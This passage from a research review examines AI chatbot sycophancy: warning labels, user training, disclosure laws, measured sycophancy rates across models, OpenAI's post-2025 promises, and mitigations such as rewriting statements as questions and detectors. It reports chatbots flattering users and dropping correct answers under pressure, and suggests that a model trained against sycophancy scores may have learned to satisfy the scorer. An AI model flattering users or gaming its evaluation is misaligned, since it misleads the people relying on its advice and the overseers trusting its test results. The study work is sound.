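Disclosing the chatbot's instructions may have had a larger effect than warning people about sycophancy, but the difference could be small. Disclosure had an effect of 0.25 on Cohen's scale, while the best estimates of the warnings' effects on people's sense of being in the right were 0.08 and 0.09. The confidence intervals for the warnings include effects of up to 0.20.

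One explanation is that people who learn that a chatbot is promoting a policy can look for objections to the policy. When a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel, they have to look for objections to their own behavior, which is less pleasant. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant evidence that the effect of disclosure on counterarguing depended on whether people already supported the policy.

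Warnings seem to have failed in political discussions too. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence caused by a sycophantic chatbot. People may find it harder to be objective about their own relationships than about a policy, but if this finding is right, that difference cannot fully explain why warnings fail, and it matters more that the chatbot agrees with the user.

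The wording of the notices may also matter. Ibrahim and colleagues warned people about agreement and validation, whereas Orchinik and Rand warned them about one-sided information. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on topics such as gun control and immigration. One-sided facts changed people's attitudes more than validation did, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A person who reads a sycophancy warning might therefore discount the compliments and still accept the selective facts. None of these experiments tested a banner warning that a chatbot may leave out the reasons against a user's view.

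Ibrahim and colleagues suggest general warnings may not feel personally relevant, because people tend to think others are more easily influenced than themselves. This may be part of the explanation, but Orchinik and Rand's warning was just as general and still reduced persuasion. Their participants may have more easily seen that the warning applied to them because the chatbot openly disagreed with them.

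### When the warned chatbot is right

A warning that makes misleading advice less persuasive may do the same to good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds over three rounds.

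Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored the political party they opposed. A stronger version of this message also described Sam Altman's links to that party and showed him with one of its politicians. Another group read an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct them.

Among people who saw no notice, 34% gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger partisan warning. Compared with no notice, the average change in belief was 28% smaller with that warning and 23% smaller with the milder partisan one. The even-handed notice had no detectable effect. People who saw the stronger warning wrote longer messages and argued more, so they were resisting the chatbot's arguments rather than ignoring them.

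Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in generative AI after their warnings, which suggests the distrust was fairly specific. But people can keep their general trust and still reject a particular piece of good advice, and the experiments did not include a chatbot meant to inform people impartially.

A sycophancy warning might do less damage than a warning about partisan bias, because it gives people a reason to discount agreement but not disagreement. In the earlier calculation, users lost no correct answers by ignoring an adviser's agreement, but they did lose some by ignoring its disagreement. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants made the more harmful mistake, discounting a chatbot that disagreed with them and was correct by economists' standards. Whether people would apply a sycophancy warning only to agreement is untested.

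General calls for skepticism seem less promising. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI whose accuracy fell during the experiment. According to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, encouraging participants to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

### Teaching people about sycophancy

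Training can explain more than a banner and show people what to do differently. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a short course with 60 people with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by usefulness in an imaginary survival situation, discussed their choices with GPT-4o, and submitted a final ranking. They did this twice before the training and twice after.

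Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that experts would not have put in the top six. Each extra wrong item in a first ranking predicted about 0.26 more wrong items in the chatbot's recommendation. The more of a person's mistakes the chatbot repeated, the less accurate their final ranking tended to be.

Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. About half then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while the others learned to leave their assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. The odds that the chatbot repeated a wrong item at exactly the same rank were about three-quarters lower for the second group than for the first. But the chatbot repeated as many of the wrong items overall, and final rankings did not significantly improve.

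Koyuturk and colleagues found that the chatbot's answers changed, but the change did not help people reach better answers. The specifically trained group also started with closer agreement between its rankings of wrong items and the chatbot's, so some of the later fall in agreement may have been chance. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment compares two kinds of advice and cannot show whether knowing about sycophancy helps.

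A general lesson about AI can make reliance worse. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 final-year students in Estonia eight mathematics puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Some students first read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, while the others read only a short introduction.

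| Text | Accepted wrong answers (over-reliance) | Rejected right answers (under-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 56% | 19% |
| Full lesson | 49% | 37% |

Only the increase in under-reliance was statistically significant. Students who read the introduction accepted right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the lesson cut that gap to 14 points. The lesson made students more distrustful without making them better at telling good answers from bad. But the sample was tiny, so the data are consistent with anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise.

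Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment to support the idea that a false sense of understanding makes people rely on AI more. The results do not show that, since students who read the lesson accepted fewer of ChatGPT's answers, both right and wrong. The experiment also did not test sycophancy, because ChatGPT had answered the puzzles without knowing what any student thought.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that one lesson about AI did improve how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

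Short lessons may do more good if they say when to be careful. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, intention to ask it riskier questions averaged 3.1 in the control group, 2.7 after the images and 2.4 after the animation. Intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change. General warnings rarely produce such selective caution, although the trial measured intentions rather than behavior.

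People who learn to protect themselves from a sycophantic chatbot may still pass on what it tells them. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extended the simulation by Chandra and colleagues so that each user later talked to another person. As in the original simulation, knowing about the sycophancy protected users well, but informed users still passed on 85 to 95% as much bias as unsuspecting ones.

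Konigsberg suggests that listeners do not question an informed user's slightly biased opinions because they sound reasonable. But the simulated listener trusts everyone equally, so the simulation does not test this explanation. The simulated listener has also heard nothing about the subject from anyone else. Friends with other sources of information would probably absorb less of the bias.

### What the law requires

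Current disclosure rules mostly require the kind of notice that had no effect in these experiments. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, applicable since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system. The AI label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested follows the same principle.

California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake such a chatbot for a human, its operator must clearly tell users that it is not. The operator must also regularly remind users it knows are minors. The law does not require a warning about sycophancy.

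New York's Senate Bill S9051B would ban AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. It was still a proposal when Ibrahim and colleagues discussed it in June 2026.

These notices can still be useful for other reasons. Someone who has grown attached to a companion chatbot should know that it is not a person, whether or not this changes their opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that their results do not apply to social media feeds, where people may not know that AI produced what they are reading.

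State attorneys general have asked for more than notices. In December 2025, according to Konigsberg, 42 of them wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. The letter created no legal duty, but attorneys general can investigate and sue companies under existing laws. The demand for OpenAI's records in June 2026 shows that their interest continued.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose that rules for persuasive chatbots should borrow from the EU's law on political advertising, which requires advertisers to identify their sponsors and explain how they target people. Chatbot operators would have to disclose what they have instructed their chatbots to achieve. Regulators would need to be able to check these disclosures, because operators could lie.

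Such a rule would be harder to apply to sycophancy, which usually comes from training rather than from an instruction to flatter. The closest thing to such an instruction that OpenAI could have disclosed in April 2025 was the line in ChatGPT's system prompt telling it to "try to match the user's vibe". Few readers would have understood from this that ChatGPT might endorse a terrible business plan.

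## Changing the model and the way people consult it

Warning people about a sycophantic chatbot does not change how it behaves. If a developer changes the chatbot itself, people have a reason to trust it again, but only to the extent that its behavior has improved. By 2026, several research groups and companies had measured that improvement.

### How sycophantic chatbots were in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides some of the best figures on everyday use. It covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. A version of Claude, used as an automatic grader, judged whether Claude gave deserved praise, spoke frankly and held its position when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about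 spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Relationships were the topic of only 12% of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Anthropic then trained new models on invented relationship conversations based on how users push back. It tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new training, because much else changed between the two models. The test may also favor newer models, because it uses conversations in which older ones failed.

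In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often models reverse an opinion to suit the user. They asked 17 models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after a pet, were good or bad. They put each question to a model 30 times and kept the question only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. Then, in new conversations, a user who preferred the opposite answer asked the same question. Depending on the model, between 5% and 56% of the replies reversed the original verdict.

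Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest reversal rate, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, had the highest. None of the eight commercial models exceeded 17.5%. Among the 12 models scored on a public leaderboard, the more capable ones reversed less often. The average rate was 39% for education, 32% for relationships and 13% for health.

Jiang and colleagues count every reversal as sycophancy. That is fair when the advice is about cleaning up after a pet, but a person's preferences can be a good reason to change advice about a purchase. The commercial models they tested were mostly smaller, cheaper versions, so the range may not include the companies' best models.

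Even two models from one company can differ greatly in how often they give way to users on factual questions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions together with a user's suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so only some of these changes were sycophantic. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, which may be true even if Sonnet 5 still gives way often.

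A model can also do well on one test and badly on another that differs by a few words. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about choices between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. On average, the models agreed 48% of the time when the question was neutral, such as "Is Willow the better choice?" They agreed 41% of the time when the user wrote "Willow is the better choice, right?" and 68% when the user ended with "maybe?" instead.

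Newer models tended to resist "right?" more than older ones did. But 105 of the 106 models agreed more often when the user wrote "I've settled on Willow" before the neutral question than when the user asked only that question. Compared with the neutral question alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 percentage points less often when the user asked "right?" and 48 points more often when the user first stated the settled preference.

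Jiang and colleagues found that the same model reversed itself in at most 17.5% of replies, probably because they tested it only on questions on which it had a firm opinion. Parikh cannot say why newer models resist "right?". If developers trained them against such phrases, a test that reused those phrases would make sycophancy appear fixed even if other phrases still triggered it. Parikh therefore recommends rewording the test, which costs about a dollar per model to run, for each new release.

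### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI made several promises in its posts of April and May 2025. Outsiders can partly check them against its later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

| Promise | What OpenAI has done since | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Train models away from sycophancy | Rewarded GPT-5 in training for low sycophancy scores | Yes |
| Test for sycophancy before release | Published test results for GPT-5 | Yes, for GPT-5 |
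| Let problems with behavior block a release | Introduced alignment tests that can block internal use of a model | Unconfirmed for sycophancy |
| Document small updates | Published a safety report on updates to GPT-5.6 | At least once |
| Offer early testing to volunteers "in some cases" | No clear evidence | Unclear |
| Give testers' impressions more weight | A matter of internal decisions | Outsiders cannot tell |

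OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that changing the model can reduce sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was less common in the fast version's replies than in GPT-4o's, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

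OpenAI did not publish the rates behind those percentages, so a 75% reduction could mean a fall from 4% of replies to 1%, or from 40% to 10%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests scored replies in a similar way, GPT-5 may have learned to satisfy the scoring method as well as to be less sycophantic.

OpenAI acknowledges in the same card that system prompts affect a model's replies less than training does. The change it made to ChatGPT's system prompt just before the rollback was therefore a quick but limited remedy.

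The promise to block releases is harder to verify. OpenAI's account of GPT-5's sycophancy tests gives no score that would have stopped the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment tests that come before staff can widely use a model like Astra. But OpenAI introduced these safeguards because Astra is so capable of attacking computer systems, and the seven main safety points at the top of the card do not mention sycophancy.

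In August 2026 OpenAI published a safety report on updates to GPT-5.6, which fits its promise to document incremental changes. The GPT-6 Astra card also has a dated log of corrections, including one for health test results that a misconfigured evaluation had distorted.

Improving the newest model did not help people who stayed with an old one. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*).

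### Turning statements into questions

A developer can also reduce sycophancy by changing what the model reads. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests whether a chatbot is more sycophantic when a user states a view than when the user asks about it. The researchers took yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements that varied in certainty, in whether they affirmed or denied the claim, and in whether they began with "I" or "the user". They gave the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two other language models graded the replies.

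The models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions. Their responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy on the graders' scale. They were more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain, and when the prompt said "I believe" rather than "the user believes".

AISI then tried two ways of rewriting statements. In the one-step version, AISI instructed the model to rephrase the user's message as a question before answering. In the two-step version, one model rewrote the message and another answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Both worked much better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and the two-step version worked best.

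Direct instructions can still help with some problems. The Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports that in a Georgia Tech simulation, telling a chatbot not to merely agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

AISI's graders judged single replies to invented messages on topics without a clear right answer. No users took part, so the study does not show whether rewriting helps people follow right advice or reject wrong advice. Rewriting should weaken false support for a user's view, but it might also weaken the support that a correct view deserves.

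Parikh's results suggest that phrasing a message as a question is not enough to prevent sycophancy. "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?" drew more agreement than the same question without the first sentence. Parikh also found that models agreed less with confident users than with tentative ones, while AISI found more sycophancy towards confident users. AISI graded whole replies and Parikh counted one-word answers, which may explain some of the difference. A model's "yes" to a tentative user may also mean only that the option might be better. Leaving out a preference altogether is therefore better than trying to express it with the right amount of doubt.

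A rewriter should remove the opinion, which suggests an answer, and keep the facts that an adviser needs. The banana question from Reddit would be better as, "Someone feels unwell after eating bananas. What might explain it?" AISI did not test whether its rewriters kept such facts.

### Flagging individual replies

General warnings apply even to sound replies, whereas a detector could flag only the replies that look sycophantic. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on replies from their stance-reversal test, without giving the detectors the user's message or the model's original opinion.

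The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen reversal as more suspicious than a randomly chosen reply in which the model had kept its opinion. Guessing would score 50%. The best detector averaged 70% across five families of models. The best score for GPT models was 65%, and every detector was close to guessing on replies from GPT-5.6 Luna. Language models with no special training for the task did little better than guessing overall.

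A detector trained on replies from nine open models reached about 79% when tested on GPT models. This is the more realistic test, because a detector will be used on models that didn't exist when it was trained. Surprisingly, this detector beat those trained on GPT's own replies, though its training set was larger and more varied.

Detectors this weak would raise many false alarms. The best one was right about 65% of the time when half the replies were reversals, but GPT models in the study reversed their opinion in only about 12% of replies. If the detector was equally accurate on both kinds of reply, then out of 1,000 replies it would flag 78 of the 120 reversals and 308 of the 880 others. Only about one flag in five would be correct, so users who distrusted every flagged reply would mostly be rejecting advice that had not changed to please them.

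A company could do better by asking the model the question again without the user's opinion and flagging the reply if the two answers differed. Jiang and colleagues found the reversals through much the same comparison. Asking twice would require more computing, and the researchers did not test whether either kind of flag helps users make better decisions.

### Withholding advice and answering first

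A chatbot could also decline to give a verdict when it detects that its answer depends on what the user wants to hear. This is a form of abstention, in which a system withholds advice that might be poor. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how abstention affects people's use of the advice they still receive.

In the experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could change their choice. One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to help, and the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers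 recorded how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to take advice. Willingness fell among everyone else, but that fall could be due to chance. Weighted by group size, the two effects cancel out almost exactly, so a company that looked only at the average would have concluded that abstention did nothing.

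Experts who always received advice from the AI accepted less of it as the experiment went on. When their own first answer was poor, the share who accepted the advice fell from 57% to 41%. Among experts whose AI sometimes abstained, that share rose from 61% to 67%. These experts also reported less mental effort, and an exploratory analysis suggests that more of their final answers were good.

This is some evidence that abstention makes people who think they know the subject more likely to accept right advice. The experiment cannot show whether it also makes them more likely to reject wrong advice, because all the AI's advice was good. The researchers chose at random which decisions the AI would skip, so its abstentions were no indication of the quality of its other advice. Experts still accepted more of that advice, so abstention might also lead them to accept more wrong advice.

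Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the AI's advice, as did the participants at West Point, so neither experiment can show whether committing to an answer first improves reliance. Committing first could help people notice when the AI's answer differs from theirs, but it could also make them defend their own. Since people already tend to be too attached to their own estimates, it might protect them from wrong advice but also lead them to reject some correct advice.

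A sycophantic chatbot may repeat a user's mistakes if the user reveals their answer, as in the survival exercise run by Koyuturk and colleagues. Users who write their answer down privately and then ask a neutral question can learn more from the chatbot's agreement, because it has not seen their answer. This proposal is based on reasoning and needs to be tested with both right and wrong advice.

### When a model stops accepting good evidence

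Developers can make a chatbot less sycophantic by training it to hold its position, but a user who objects is sometimes right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured two ways a model changes its answer. A model yields without support if it gives up a correct answer because the user doubts it, and updates rationally if it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence, such as a passage from a reference work.

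The researchers trained four small open models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. The table shows the effect on Meta's Llama 3.1 in percentage points. A good result would be a negative number in the third column and a positive one in the fourth.

| Task | Training | Yielding without support | Accepting good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 |
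| Checking facts | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| Mathematics | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only to resist pressure made it much more stubborn. Training it also to change its answer when warranted solved this problem on factual claims, but on mathematics it made the model yield more to unsupported doubt. Across four models and four tasks, the combined training failed to improve both abilities in seven of 16 cases. Qwen3, the most resistant model at the start, yielded more often on every task after it was trained against pressure.

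A rough calculation shows how the gain and loss can cancel out. Suppose that users challenge every one of Llama's answers to the fact-checking questions, offering only doubt when the model is right and good evidence when it is wrong. Before training, the model was right on 63% of the questions, gave up 91% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 80% of its mistakes, so it would end up right about 35% of the time. Training against pressure would leave that figure about the same, because the additional correct answers the model kept would only offset the mistakes it no longer fixed and a small drop in its initial accuracy. A company that reported only the increase in correct answers kept under pressure would show a large improvement.

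Larger commercial models show a similar pattern. In the multiple-choice test by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 resisted users' suggestions much better than Sonnet 5, but it was also less willing to accept the same suggestions from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. Opus 5 adopted 27% of suggestions from reliable sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. That was only slightly more than the 21% it adopted when a user offered them as an unsupported opinion. Instructions against sycophancy made models less responsive to both users and reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

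The researchers suggest that models give a user's claim too much weight as evidence, and that this explains factual sycophancy better than a drive to win approval. To test this, they told models that an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models followed the user's mistaken claims about as often as before. If this account is right, developers need to teach models to judge how well supported a claim is. Training a model only to change its answers less often would make it less sycophantic but no better at judging claims.

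A chatbot can also overcorrect in tone. In its report on Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes an improvement in sycophancy but also mentions "wet blanket" responses, meaning ones that dampen a user's enthusiasm.

People may benefit from some challenge. Lee describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its usual settings. People who were challenged felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful messages, but those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to return. The popular model had much the same effects as the agreeable chatbot.

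But people can feel they have learned something without judging more accurately. A chatbot that objects to everything is no better a guide to whether the user is right than one that agrees with everything, because neither one's answers depend on the facts.

### What a public correction could contain

A company that has released a sycophantic model could tell people which advice to reconsider and how much of the sycophancy remains. No experiment described so far tested a complete correction of this kind, but there is evidence for some of its parts.

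| Item | Support |
|---|---|
| Dates and versions affected | Reasoned proposal |
| Kinds of use affected | Indirect: a lesson on health questions made people warier of the riskier ones only |
| Sycophancy rates before and after, measured with new wording | Tests on models show that wording matters; effect on readers untested |
| How often the model accepts good evidence, before and after | Tests on models show that it can fall; effect on readers untested |
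| Faults that remain | Indirect: quoting a chatbot's instructions halved its political influence |
| A check that users can run | Reveals reversals in models; effect on users untested |

OpenAI could easily have provided the first two items for the April 2025 update, since by 2 May it had published both the dates and a description of the harmful replies. It could have used them in a notice advising anyone who had asked ChatGPT about a relationship, a medicine or a business plan on those days to ask again or consult someone else. The restored version was also somewhat sycophantic, so the notice would have had to say that earlier and later advice had the problem too.

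OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had no "before" figure ready to publish. It could still have tested the withdrawn and restored versions side by side. Such figures are most useful as plain rates for each kind of use, like Anthropic's 25% sycophancy rate for relationships, and they are more convincing if someone outside the company measures them.

A company should be specific when it states its model's remaining faults, since general banners did not clearly reduce a chatbot's influence. It could write, for example, that the model still tends to drop correct answers when users object, and that users should ask it for reasons before accepting a change.

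Users could check the model with a version of the method used by Jiang and colleagues. They would ask a question neutrally in a new chat, then ask it again in two more chats, once as someone who favors one answer and once as someone who favors the other. They would need to turn off the chatbot's memory, which could otherwise reveal what they think. If the model's answer changes to match the stated preference, it is weak evidence of which answer is right.

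One pair of answers is not enough to show sycophancy, because chatbots vary their replies even when the question stays the same. A model that gives one verdict 80% of the time and the opposite verdict 20% of the time will give conflicting verdicts in 32% of pairs without any sycophancy. Users would have to repeat each version of the question several times to tell sycophancy from random variation. Few people will do that for every question, but it may be worth the trouble before they act on advice about their health, marriage or savings.
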